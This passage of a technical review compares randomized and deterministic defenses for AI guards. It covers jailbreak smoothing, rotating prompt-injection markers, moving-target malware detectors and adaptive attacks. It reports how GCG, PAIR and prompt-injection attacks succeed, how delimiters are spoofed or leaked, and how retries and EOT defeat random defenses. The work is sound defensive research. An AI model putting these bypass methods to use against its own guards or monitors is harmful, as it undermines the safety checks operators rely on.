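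To save time, Kumar and colleagues also tested a version that checks a random selection of the shortened messages. It caught more than 90 per cent of one common type of attack with 30 per cent of the checks. But the random selection removes the certified guarantee, because it may leave out the one shortened message that would have exposed the attack.

### Voting on a language model's answers

*SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applies smoothing to a language model's replies to defend against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce something its safety training should make it refuse. The method makes *N* copies of the request and changes a percentage of the characters in each at random. The model answers every copy, and a separate program judges whether each answer is harmful. If more than half are judged harmful, the system returns one of those answers. Otherwise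 it returns one judged safe, so this majority vote blocks an attack only if the attack fails on at least half of the copies.

With ten copies, an attack succeeds only if at least six of the answers are harmful. If it survives the random changes with probability 0.2 on each copy, it succeeds about 0.6 per cent of the time. If that probability is 0.7, it succeeds about 85 per cent of the time. In the second case the vote is worse than using a single altered copy, because it stops the attack only about 15 per cent of the time instead of 30.

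Robey and colleagues express this as a formula. If *a* is the probability that the attack fails on one copy, the probability that the defense succeeds is

Σ C(*N*, *t*) *a*ᵗ (1 − *a*)ᴺ⁻ᵗ,

where the sum runs over every number of failures *t* from *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*, and C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. The difficulty is to find *a*.

Their guarantee assumes that the attack relies on a string of characters added to the request, and that this string is "*k*-unstable", meaning that the attack always fails if at least *k* of the string's characters change and always works otherwise. The value of *a* is then the probability that random changes alter at least *k* of those characters, which can be calculated by counting. Robey and colleagues based the assumption on experiments with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that uses a model's weights to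 build a string that looks like nonsense. Changing 10 per cent of the string's characters was often enough to cut the attack's success rate below 1 per cent.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) showed in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* that the assumption is too simple. They measured attack success rates after different numbers of changes. On Llama 2, the rate after *k* random character replacements was close to 0.292*e*^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013, so it declined smoothly and levelled off at 1.3 per cent instead of dropping to zero. When they replaced a continuous block of characters, it levelled off at about 4 per cent.

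They therefore allow an attack to succeed with probability at most *ε* after *k* or more changes to the attacker's string. The probability *a* is then at least (1 − *ε*) times the probability of changing at least *k* characters in that string. In their example, an organisation accepts an *ε* of 5 per cent, and the fitted curve gives *k* = 6. The message has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attacker's string, and the defense changes 24. With these figures, a single copy stops the attack at least 92 per cent of the time. Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend ten copies to reach a defense success rate of 95 per cent, more than the formula requires.

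This is more realistic, but it is a different kind of guarantee from the one for images. Cohen and colleagues' certificate covers every alteration within the radius, including those from attacks not yet invented. The value of *ε* comes from measuring a particular attack on a particular model, and a new attack may behave differently. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that their curves may not apply beyond the combinations they tested, which involved 7-billion-parameter models.

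Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, have a more general theorem with the same limitation. The defense succeeds with probability at least 1 − *ε*, where *ε* is now the chance that the whole defense fails, if

*a* ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/*ε*) / 2*N*).

The theorem guarantees a 95 per cent success rate if each copy stops the attack 89 per cent of the time with ten copies, or 62 per cent with 100. The theorem is conservative, since by the exact formula 70 per cent is enough with ten copies. Lin and colleagues connect *a* to the amount of random change by assuming that refusals increase at least in proportion to that amount. They call the rate of increase a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant sets only a maximum rate of change, so the minimum rate remains an assumption about the attack.

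### Attacks that survive the noise

All of these guarantees for language models depend on the attack being fragile or the added text being short. An attacker can avoid both conditions by rewording the request, for instance as part of a story. The harmful content is then in the meaning of the whole message, so changing a few letters doesn't remove it, just as a few typos wouldn't hide it from a human reader.

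SmoothLLM works much better against GCG than against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request in fluent prose. When Robey and colleagues used enough copies, GCG's success rate on the model Vicuna fell from 98 per cent to below 1 per cent. Against PAIR, the defense only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger gap in a separate test on Vicuna, where SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate from 94 to 7 per cent but PAIR's only from 84 to 66 per cent.

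In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) vary the wording of each copy instead of its letters. A language model paraphrases, summarises, translates or otherwise rewrites each copy before the vote, and a small trained network chooses the type of rewriting for each request. A summary, for example, might drop the fictional setting that made a harmful request look acceptable. On Vicuna, this cut the success rate of ready-made PAIR attacks from 100 to 20 per cent. When the attackers could target the defended system directly, PAIR succeeded 34 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent without the defense. Ji and colleagues do not offer a certificate.

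Disrupt-and-Rectify smoothing combines the two approaches by scrambling some characters or words and then having a model rewrite the result as normal text. Lin and colleagues compared it with the earlier methods. The table gives their results for Vicuna, with attacks prepared against the undefended model. The AutoDAN-Turbo attack combines several strategies. The last column shows how often the model followed harmless instructions correctly.

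| Defense | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN-Turbo success | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 37% | 19.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Semantic smoothing | 2.2% | 22% | 44% | 35.4% |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |

Disrupt-and-Rectify has the best overall balance, but more than a third of AutoDAN-Turbo attacks still succeed against it. Erase-and-check does well against PAIR even though its certificate doesn't cover reworded requests. It blocks a message if any of its many checks flags it, which stops more attacks but also more harmless requests. That would explain why the model followed only half as many instructions, although Kumar and colleagues found few false alarms on their own set of safe requests.

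These models are several generations old. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested defenses on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, using 100 jailbreaks collected from public sources. They were particularly interested in fluent attacks that could not be made harmless by removing a short passage. Erase-and-check had exactly the same success rate however many tokens it could erase, as expected if the attacks had no such passage. Random character changes increased the attacks' success rate. One possible reason is that misspellings hide the words that would have made the model refuse. Another is a flaw in the scoring, since Robey and colleagues had found that some judging programs count a confused reply to a garbled question as a successful jailbreak.

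The attackers in this test didn't adapt their prompts to the defenses, so a determined attacker could do better. Pratap and colleagues emphasise that the theorems are still correct. The theorems' conditions don't hold for these attacks, so the system is only as safe as the underlying model.

### The price in model calls and answer quality

A vote among ten copies needs ten answers from the model, which increased the time per request from 0.7 to 7.7 seconds in Lin and colleagues' tests. Two copies took 1.6 seconds and kept GCG's success rate on Llama 2 to no more than 1 per cent, compared with 49 per cent without a defense. But two copies are too few for a certificate based on the vote. Pratap and colleagues calculate that at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, even a unanimous vote needs at least six copies to show that most noisy copies would agree. An operator could save money by smoothing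 only the guard, which is often much smaller than the model it protects.

The loss of quality depends on the type of noise. When Robey and colleagues changed 5 per cent of characters, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7 to 70.3 per cent. Hase and colleagues changed 10 per cent and used harder tests that required full written answers. Vicuna's score for following instructions fell from 47 to 24 per cent, and the share of its answers that a judging model rated above a reference answer fell from 61.5 to 27.8 per cent. Losses this large would hardly be acceptable in a commercial chatbot.

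Gentler noise does less harm to the model's ability to follow instructions. In Ji and colleagues' tests, semantic smoothing lowered Vicuna's instruction-following score only from 46.8 to 44.2 per cent. Hase and colleagues add noise to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. They smooth only the first 20 tokens of the answer, because a model that starts by refusing usually continues to refuse. Low noise reduced PAIR's success rate to 50 per cent and left the instruction-following score at 44.4 per cent. Higher noise reduced PAIR's success rate to 30 per cent, but the score fell to 27.5 per cent.

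### More copies, less randomness

The result varies less as more copies vote. The table shows how often an attack succeeds, given its chance of surviving the random changes on a single copy.

| Copies | Survives with probability 0.2 | Survives with probability 0.4 | Survives with probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 17% | 85% |
| 100 | Less than one in a billion | About 2% | More than 99.9% |

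With 100 copies, the guard gives the same verdict almost every time unless the attack's chance of surviving is close to one half. This makes it much harder to get through by trying again. In ten tries, an attack that survives with probability 0.2 has an 89 per cent chance of getting past a single noisy copy at least once, but only a 6 per cent chance of getting past a vote among ten copies.

The smoothed classifier in Cohen and colleagues' theorem is deterministic. For each image, it returns the label that the largest share of all possible noisy copies would get. The program uses random draws only because it can't check every copy. Smoothing therefore removes most of the unpredictability that makes a noisy guard hard to map. An attacker who compares verdicts on slightly different inputs will get consistent answers from a large vote, and can search for the smoothed boundary much as they would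 search for a fixed one.

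## The case for moving-target defense: changing the system before it is learned

An attacker needs time to learn how a guard behaves. A moving-target defense changes the system's configuration over time, or between requests, so that what the attacker learns goes out of date.

### Hiding a value the attack needs

The idea comes from ordinary software security. Many attacks on programs rely on knowing where a certain piece of code sits in memory. Address-space layout randomization, now standard in operating systems, puts the parts of a program in random places, so an attack written for one layout usually just crashes the program. Instruction-set randomization scrambles a program's instructions with a secret key and unscrambles them just before they run. Code injected by an attacker was never scrambled, so unscrambling turns it into nonsense.

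How much changing a secret helps depends on how the attacker learns it. Suppose the secret is one of a million locations and each wrong guess rules out only one. The attacker needs about 500,000 guesses on average if the location is fixed and a million if it changes after every guess, so constant change only doubles the work. But if the attacker can use binary search, which needs only 20 queries here, changing the location every ten queries prevents the search from finishing.

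Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022), in *Morphence-2.0*, apply this reasoning to machine learning models, which attackers also probe with repeated queries.

### A race between learning and change

Let *L* be the time an attacker needs to find an attack that works on the current configuration, and *T* the time between changes. If attacks never carry over from one configuration to the next, the attacker spends time *L* of each period searching and has *T* − *L* left to use the attack. If *T* is shorter than *L*, the configuration changes before the attacker finds a working attack.

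Attacks often do carry over. Let *q* be the probability that an attack on one configuration also works on the next. After a fraction *q* of changes the attacker loses no time at all, and after the rest they lose *L* hours. As long as *L* is less than *T*, the share of time in which the attacker has a working attack is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*) *L*/*T*.

The table shows this share for an attacker who needs six hours to find an attack.

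| Time between changes | *q* = 0 | *q* = 0.4 | *q* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 75% | 85% | 95% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 55% | 85% |

Changing the system three times as often cuts the attacker's share by two-thirds if attacks never carry over to the new configuration, but barely affects it if they carry over 80 per cent of the time. In the second case, even changing the system faster than *L* may not help, because an attacker who arrives with a finished attack, perhaps developed on a similar public model, can use it on five configurations in a row on average (1/(1 − 0.8) = 5).

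A defender therefore has to change something the attack depends on, such as the text around a request, the generation settings, the model that answers or the guard.

### Changing the markers around untrusted text

An agent that summarises web pages sends its model a single block of text containing both the developer's instructions and the page. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in the page for the model to follow. Developers often put markers such as brackets around untrusted text and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. But an attacker who knows the closing marker can include it in the page, so the text after it seems to come from the developer.

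*To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) describes Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, which changes the markers around untrusted text for every request. The program picks a pair of markers at random from a list, puts the text between them, and names the pair in the developer's instructions to show where the text begins and ends. It can also choose among several wordings of those instructions. Assembling the prompt this way takes 0.06 milliseconds, compared with 100 to 500 milliseconds for a guard that runs a language model.

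Suppose the attacker knows the whole list of *n* pairs and guesses one. A correct guess gets through, and a wrong guess still gets through with some average probability *p*, because models sometimes follow injected instructions wherever they appear. The attack succeeds with probability

1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) *p*.

With 100 pairs and *p* at 5 per cent, the total risk is 5.95 per cent. With 1,000 pairs and *p* at 1 per cent, it is about 1.1 per cent. Most of the remaining risk comes from *p*. If *p* stays at 5 per cent, adding more markers can't bring the total below 5 per cent. The formula also assumes one guess per request, although a long text has room for several.

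Wang and colleagues therefore put much of their effort into finding markers that resist attacks even when the attacker guesses wrong. They wrote 100 pairs, tested them against variants of their 20 strongest attacks and kept the 20 pairs that failed less than 20 per cent of the time. A language model then varied the best ones over several rounds, producing 84 pairs that each failed at most 10 per cent of the time. Long rows of ordinary symbols with labels such as "BEGIN" worked best, while markers made of emoji never had a failure rate below 10 per cent.

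The wording of the instructions mattered even more. On GPT-3.5, attacks succeeded 21 per cent of the time with the best of five wordings and 95 per cent with the worst. An operator can choose a good wording once and keep it, so this part of the protection needs no randomness.

For the main test, Wang and colleagues collected 1,200 attack texts of 12 types and sent each one five times to a summarising agent that used the best markers and wording. Attacks succeeded 1.83 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5, 1.92 per cent on GPT-4, 4.28 per cent on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.17 per cent on Llama 3.3. On Llama, the success rate was 33 per cent for attacks that ask the model to play a role and 25 per cent for those that tell it to disregard earlier instructions, and an attacker can use either kind without knowing the markers.

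These rates are low, but they don't show how much the random choice contributed, because Wang and colleagues did not report results for an unprotected agent or for one that always used the same good pair. They tested attacks from earlier research, with added variants, and left adaptive attacks to future work, so they did not test the case their formula describes, in which the attacker knows the list and guesses.

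### Markers that never repeat

A list of markers is also weak because a model can be tricked into repeating a marker in its answer, and an attacker who sees it can reuse it whenever the program picks that pair again. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) replaces the list with markers that the program generates for each request from the time, a session number and a fresh random number. Each marker contains 24 characters that an outsider can't realistically guess, and a leaked marker is useless for the next request.

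They compared the two versions using 16 fixed texts, most of them attacks. One attack, from research published after the original defense, combines disguised spelling with an urgent tone. On Llama 3.3, it succeeded in 88 of 100 attempts against markers from the list and 38 of 100 against fresh ones. On a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 45 and 38, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The success rate of another attack, which splits its instructions into pieces, fell from 87 to 13 per cent on Llama, in 30 attempts with each version.

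Unpredictability probably doesn't explain these improvements. The attack texts were the same in every attempt and did not draw on markers from earlier answers, so an attacker gained nothing from the list being public. The new markers also look different from many of the old ones, and Wang and colleagues had already found that a marker's appearance strongly affects how well it works. Testing one fixed marker in the new style would help separate the effect of appearance from that of unpredictability.

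One attack got the model to reveal a marker from the list in 47 per cent of attempts, but never a fresh one. Another attack, which asked the model to repeat its markers, worked every time with both listed and fresh markers. Fresh markers don't prevent that leak, but they make a leaked marker useless for later requests. This is the race in the form most favourable to the defender, since *T* is a single request and knowing one marker doesn't help an attacker predict the next.

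### Changing the settings or the model

A language model produces a probability for every possible next token, and the operator's settings determine how it chooses among them. A higher "temperature", for example, makes unlikely tokens more common. *FlexLLM* (Chen, Guo and Yan, 2024) tests many combinations of settings on harmful requests in advance and assigns each combination a probability of being chosen. For every request, it draws a combination at random, along with one of several wordings of the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

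The comparison includes partial versions of the method that use only one fixed combination or a random combination each time. The table shows the average success rate across the four attacks tested.

| Model | One fixed combination | Random combinations | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 50.5% | 49% | 14.5% |
| Vicuna | 11.5% | 13% | 2.5% |
| Falcon | 10.5% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Guanaco | 5% | 5.5% | 0% |
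| Llama 2 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% |

Random settings alone made a clear difference only on Falcon. Most of the improvement came from selecting good settings and prompts, which an operator could also do just once. Chen and colleagues report that two attacks never succeeded in their adaptive test, but they ran that test on Llama 2, where both attacks had already failed without any defense.

Letting users choose the settings is risky. On Dolphin without a defense, attackers who searched for the most favourable settings raised the success rate of GCG, the attack that adds a nonsense string, from 6 to 38 per cent. A provider can prevent this by choosing the settings itself, at random or otherwise.

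An earlier paper, *Jailbreaker in Jail* (Chen, Paliwal and Yan, 2023), changes which model answers. Its system sends each request to eight models, filters out answers that are harmful or unhelpful, and picks one of the rest at random. In a test with only four attack prompts, up to three of the eight models gave a harmful answer to the same attack, but the combined system never did. Most of that safety comes from the filter, because once it has removed the harmful answers, picking the first remaining answer is as safe as picking a random one.

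### Changing the guard: the malware tests

Malware detectors offer better evidence about changing the guard itself, because attackers have tested several moving-target schemes with attacks designed to defeat them. These detectors label programs as harmful or harmless, and an attacker tries to alter a harmful program so that the detector labels it harmless but it still works. Rashid and Such (2023) tested four schemes in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*.

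| Scheme | Models it uses | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMTD | Altered copies of one neural network | Makes new copies when the system is idle |
| Morphence | Altered copies of one base model | Replaces all copies after a set number of queries |
| MTDeep | Several neural networks | Draws a model for each query, with probabilities from game theory |
| StratDef | Models of different kinds, such as decision trees and neural networks | Draws a model for each query, with probabilities that depend on the expected attack |

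Morphence, a moving-target defense, makes several copies of a base model (ten, for example) and adds random noise to each copy's weights. It then retrains each copy on differently altered data to restore its accuracy, and also trains some copies on adversarial examples. For each input, it returns the prediction of the most confident copy. It replaces the whole set of copies after 1,000 queries.

Rashid and Such tried two main kinds of attack. In one, the attacker trained four substitute models on the detector's verdicts, altered a harmful program until it fooled at least three of them, and then sent it to the real detector. At best, this fooled the detector 96 per cent of the time on two collections of Android programs. On a collection of Windows programs, where the test rules allowed the attacker to add features but not remove them, the best result was 42 per cent.

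In the other attack, the attacker added features from harmless programs to the harmful one, and removed features where the rules allowed, until the verdict changed. An attacker who knew only the verdicts succeeded an average of 72 per cent of the time on one Android collection, 90 per cent on the other, and 69 per cent on the Windows one. These averages include some fixed detectors that Rashid and Such tested for comparison. StratDef and Morphence generally did better than the other two schemes. On one Android collection, the query attack fooled StratDef only about 20 per cent of the time.

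A moving defense should at least stop a successful attack from working again, so Rashid and Such submitted each successful program 100 times. In tests of the substitute attack, the programs evaded DeepMTD, Morphence and MTDeep every time. They evaded StratDef 95 per cent of the time on one Android dataset, 65 per cent on the other and 53 per cent on the Windows dataset. Morphence failed every time partly because all 100 attempts may come before its next change.

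### Why the changes achieved so little

Some of the schemes hardly changed. MTDeep's calculated best strategy was to always use the same model, so it behaved like a fixed detector. DeepMTD made new copies only during idle time, and its verdicts varied very little.

Another problem is that copies trained from the same base on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, which raises *q*. If one altered program fools most of the copies, the attacker doesn't need to know which copy will answer. Rashid and Such searched for attacks that carry over between models by first checking their programs against several kinds of substitute model. They recommend combining very different kinds of model, as StratDef does, but this requires several kinds that are all accurate enough to use.

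Morphence's changes also depend on the number of queries, which an attacker can discover and influence. Rashid and Such sent one program 10,000 times, and the points at which the verdict changed suggested that Morphence switched to a new set of models about every 1,000 queries. An attacker who knows this can finish an attack between two changes. Attacks evaded most of the detectors in the study in fewer than 100 to 150 queries. If *L* is 150 queries and *T* is 1,000, the attacker has a working attack for 85 per cent of each period, even if nothing learned in one period carries over to the next.

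This calculation assumes that the attacker sends all the queries. On a busy service where only one query in 100 comes from the attacker, the models change after about ten of the attacker's queries, far too few to complete the attack. But a busy service also has less time to prepare new models. Amich and colleagues point out that the system must not use up its stored sets of models before the next set is ready. If there is one spare set, a new set takes an hour to train and ten queries arrive each second, each set must last for at least 36,000 queries. At one query in 100, the attacker then gets at least 360 queries against each set.

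Rashid and Such recommend changes that depend on time or chance rather than on users' queries, and advise defenders to assume that attackers will discover the schedule. If the system picks a model at random for each request, there is no schedule to discover, but the attacker can still look for inputs that fool most of the models.

### Updating in response to attacks

Companies that sell guards already change them often, but in response to new attacks. Swanda, Chang and colleagues at Cisco (2025) describe such a system in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks*. They argue that attackers can get past every current detector under some conditions, so defenders should concentrate on responding quickly. Analysts first write a rule to recognise the text patterns of a new attack, and they can release it quickly. Releasing a retrained detection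 model takes several days to several weeks, because it may block harmless requests that the old one allowed. For part of that time, the new model runs alongside the old one without affecting customers.

Each version stays unchanged after release and gives the same output for the same input. The boundary moves from one version to the next, but the operator can return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. The operator also keeps a record of every change for audits. Swanda and colleagues don't report how many attacks the system stops.

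Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a system that automates most of this work at Sangfor, a Chinese security company. When a new kind of attack gets past the guard, people confirm it and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples, check them and keep mainly those that the current guard gets wrong or classifies with low confidence. The system retrains the guard from its original base model on all the examples kept from this and earlier attacks. The system releases the new version only if it does well on the new attack and has not become much worse on any earlier one.

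An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, while the company's staff had needed 40 to 90 hours. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data. Ming and colleagues measured the guard with the F1 score, which is 100 if the guard catches every harmful message and raises no false alarms. On one type of misinformation, the score rose from 22 to 99 after an update and was still 99 four versions later.

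An update of this kind is meant to bring *q* close to zero for known attacks, so that the attacker has to find something new. With random rotation, an attack that works on two of ten configurations continues to work a fifth of the time as long as the system keeps drawing from the same ten. Ming and colleagues also tested the guard on separately produced examples of three jailbreak techniques, where it scored between 92 and 97, so it had learned more than the wording of the attacks it had seen. They did not report a test in which attackers adapted to each new version.

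But an update can't begin until someone notices the attack. Suppose an attacker needs 100 hours to find each new attack and the defender notices it 24 hours after its first use. With a 20-hour update, the attacker has a working attack 31 per cent of the time (44 hours out of 144). With a 65-hour update, the figure is 47 per cent. If the defender takes two weeks to notice, the figures are 78 and 80 per cent, so the faster update makes almost no difference.

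Scheduled or random changes can interrupt an attack nobody has noticed, which is their main advantage over updates. An operator can use both, for example by generating fresh markers for every request and updating the guard whenever a new attack appears. Rashid and Such suggest combining them more closely, by having the system look for signs of an attack in the sequence of queries and change its models when it finds them.

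## The case for determinism: randomness helps those who try again and hinders testing

A guard that makes a new random draw for every request gives attackers another chance after each failure, which is the first reason Lucas and colleagues give for avoiding randomness. They add that random defenses are hard to test, so researchers can easily mistake a weak one for a strong one.

### The retry argument

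Lucas and colleagues call the advantage of resending the same input the "Nag Factor", a term from research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in.

Suppose a random guard gives the right verdict on a particular harmful request with probability *p*. If the draws are independent, it is right *N* times in a row with probability *p*ᴺ. With *p* = 0.99 and *N* = 100, this is about 0.37, so an attacker who sends the request 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once.

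Now suppose the operator draws the seed once, before deploying the guard, and keeps it. The chance that this draw gives the right verdict is still 0.99, and because the verdict never changes, that is also the chance that the guard is right on all 100 tries.

The comparison holds only as an average over seeds or over many inputs, although Lucas and colleagues write it for a single input as *p*ᴺ ≤ *q*, where *q* is the fixed version's chance of being right. Once the operator has chosen a seed, the fixed guard is either right about a given request every time or wrong every time. If it is wrong, the random guard does better on that request, because it still blocks 99 tries out of 100.

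How much retries help also depends on how the errors are spread. The three guards in the table all block 95 per cent of harmful requests on the first try. The table's figures give the share of requests that never get through.

| Guard | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed seed | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Random, blocks every request with probability 0.95 | 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| Random, always blocks nine requests in ten and blocks the rest half the time | 95% | 90% | 90% |

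The last guard loses only five points however long the attacker persists, because most of its verdicts are never in doubt.

Lucas and colleagues measured the effect on randomized smoothing using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test picture, sorted the results into groups, and took the majority label in each group as one prediction. The fixed version used the same noise for every prediction. Even though the attacker didn't alter the pictures, the random version's accuracy fell below the fixed version's as the number of tries grew. This happened at every group size, including the usual 100 copies.

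With votes this large, the loss comes from inputs on which the vote is close. If each of 100 copies has a 40 per cent chance of getting the wrong label, their vote is rarely wrong, but the chance that at least one of 100 such votes is wrong is about 82 per cent.

Language models' own refusals vary in the same way, because the models usually choose their words partly at random. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 plainly worded harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model judged whether each reply was a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of requests got more than one kind of reply across the 20 runs. Even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely word, 5 to 12 per cent did. Larsen attributes this to tiny differences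 in how graphics processors do arithmetic and to inconsistent judging.

Most of the requests therefore behaved like those that the last guard in the table always blocks. The unstable ones were concentrated where the rules are unclear. On one model, about 89 per cent of requests for copyrighted material were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. However, 20 runs can't rule out rare failures. A request that the model answers one time in a hundred would still be refused in all 20 runs about 82 per cent of the time.

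### Fixed-seed copies of three random defenses

A fixed seed removes the benefit of retries, but it might also remove whatever protection the randomness gave. To test this, Lucas and colleagues made fixed-seed copies of three randomized defenses and attacked both versions on CIFAR-10. Their attacker had full access to the classifier and altered each picture slightly, in small steps, to make the classifier mislabel it.

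For randomized smoothing, the fixed and random versions were equally robust once each prediction used about five noisy copies. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the protection comes from averaging over several nearby points, which works just as well if the points never change. The next defense adds noise to a picture, then adjusts it step by step towards pictures that an energy-based model scores as typical. Its fixed and random versions performed nearly identically, even with only one noisy copy.

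The exception was DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, the kind of model used in many image generators. The random version classified 88 per cent of attacked pictures correctly. Accuracy fell to 67 per cent with one fixed seed, but was 83 per cent with two alternating seeds and matched the random version with three.

Lucas and colleagues point out that 67 is about three-quarters of 88, so most of the protection must come from the noise removal, which is deterministic. But the share of successful attacks also rose from 12 to 33 per cent, which is a large increase if the randomness contributes little. The quick recovery is also odd, because two seeds offer hardly any unpredictability and an attacker who knows both could look for an alteration that works with either. The attack program may have been bad at handling noise that changed between steps,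 in which case the 83 per cent reflects the program's weakness more than DiffPure's strength.

Later research supports the suspicion that the attacks were too weak. *ADBM* (Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a stronger attack on DiffPure that follows the whole noise-removal process more accurately. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) went further and gave the attacker every random draw the defense would use. The table shows the share of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures that DiffPure or a close variant still classified correctly in successive tests.

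| Test | Attacker knows the draws | Still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' original test | No | 71.3% |
| Best practice in 2023 | No | 51.1% |
| Li and colleagues | No | 45.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | 16.8% |

Liu and colleagues also compared two versions of the defense. Both add random noise at the start and then remove it, but one also adds new random noise during the removal. When the attacker knew only the starting noise, the version without later noise lost almost all its protection, while the other kept much of it. The version with later noise collapsed only when the attacker knew that noise as well. Liu and colleagues conclude that DiffPure's robustness comes mainly from randomness, the opposite of what Lucas and colleagues found.

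Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, report a similar drop, from 71.9 to 23.7 per cent, when the attacker and the defense used the same fixed noise. They explain that the alterations that work best against different seeds are almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.08, so an attacker who prepares for one seed is poorly prepared for another.

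They also prepared alterations against one fixed seed and tried them on another, and the classifier still labeled 77.4 per cent of pictures correctly. Neither seed changed during that test, yet the defense held up as well as with fresh randomness because the attacker didn't know the noise. An operator who fixes DiffPure's seed and keeps it secret might therefore lose little protection at first, but an attacker who can query the system often enough could search for alterations that work against that seed. If the seed leaks, the defense loses most of its protection.

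Lucas and colleagues' claim therefore holds up well for smoothing, where a vote already averages out the random draws, but their own DiffPure result makes it unsafe to assume that every random defense can be replaced by a fixed copy with a public seed.

### Why random defenses look stronger than they are

An attacker with full access to a classifier usually relies on gradients, which show how to change an input slightly so that the classifier's error grows fastest. If the defense changes at random between steps, each gradient comes from a slightly different classifier, and the attack may fail to find an input that fools the defense. The tester then sees a low success rate even though such inputs exist.

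Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, named this problem and showed how common it was. An obfuscated gradient is one that a defense's design makes useless to attackers. Besides randomness, the causes include operations that have no gradient and very long computations in which gradients shrink to nothing or explode. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a leading machine learning conference, whose developers had presented them all as robust to attackers with full access. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team broke six of those completely and one partly.

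Against randomness, they used a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). If the defense changes an input *x* with a random transformation *t* before classifying it with *f*, the attacker aims at the average result over all transformations. The gradient of that average equals the average of the gradients, which the attacker can estimate from *m* draws:

∇E[*f*(*t*(*x*))] = E[∇*f*(*t*(*x*))] ≈ (1/*m*) Σ ∇*f*(*t*ⱼ(*x*)).

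One of the defenses resized each picture at random and placed it at a random position in a larger frame, with 32 possible sizes and 12,528 combinations of size and position. Its developers thought it "computationally impossible" to attack so many combinations at once, and their own best attack left 32.8 per cent of pictures correctly classified. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to zero by using 30 random draws at each step of their attack. They counted a picture as fooling the classifier only if it was misclassified ten times out of ten, so luck doesn't explain the result.

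A small sample is enough because an alteration that works on a few dozen random combinations usually works on most of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore warn defenders that a huge number of possible draws doesn't make an attack correspondingly harder. They also recommend checking an attack by fixing the randomness and running it again. If it still fails, the attack is probably faulty.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke another group of published defenses and found that randomness rarely helps unless the design has a principled reason for it. One later defense, BaRT, applies a series of randomly chosen transformations to each picture, and researchers took three years to break it. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found that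 AutoAttack, a widely used set of standard attacks, did worse against defenses of this type than a basic EOT attack, even when AutoAttack averaged over ten draws. A developer who tested only with AutoAttack would have overestimated the defense.

Randomness can also make a defense look weaker than it is. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) describes a classifier that can reject inputs, and notes that even an ordinary picture will probably be rejected at least once if it is submitted often enough. A test that runs many attacks on each picture and keeps the worst result would count that rejection as a successful attack. The paper's tests therefore used the same noise throughout each series of attacks. The counting rule matters a great deal because an alteration that fools a classifier half the time has a 99.9 per cent chance of succeeding at least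 once in ten tries, but only a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding all ten times.

Random guards also take more work to test. In Larsen's tests of Llama 3.1 at temperature 1, a single reply matched the model's usual behaviour on a request only 90 per cent of the time. Rare failures take even more testing to rule out, since a tester needs about 300 tries without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a guard lets a given request through less than one time in a hundred. A collection of 10,000 requests would therefore need about three million tests, compared with 10,000 for a deterministic guard.

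### Training a model to ignore the noise

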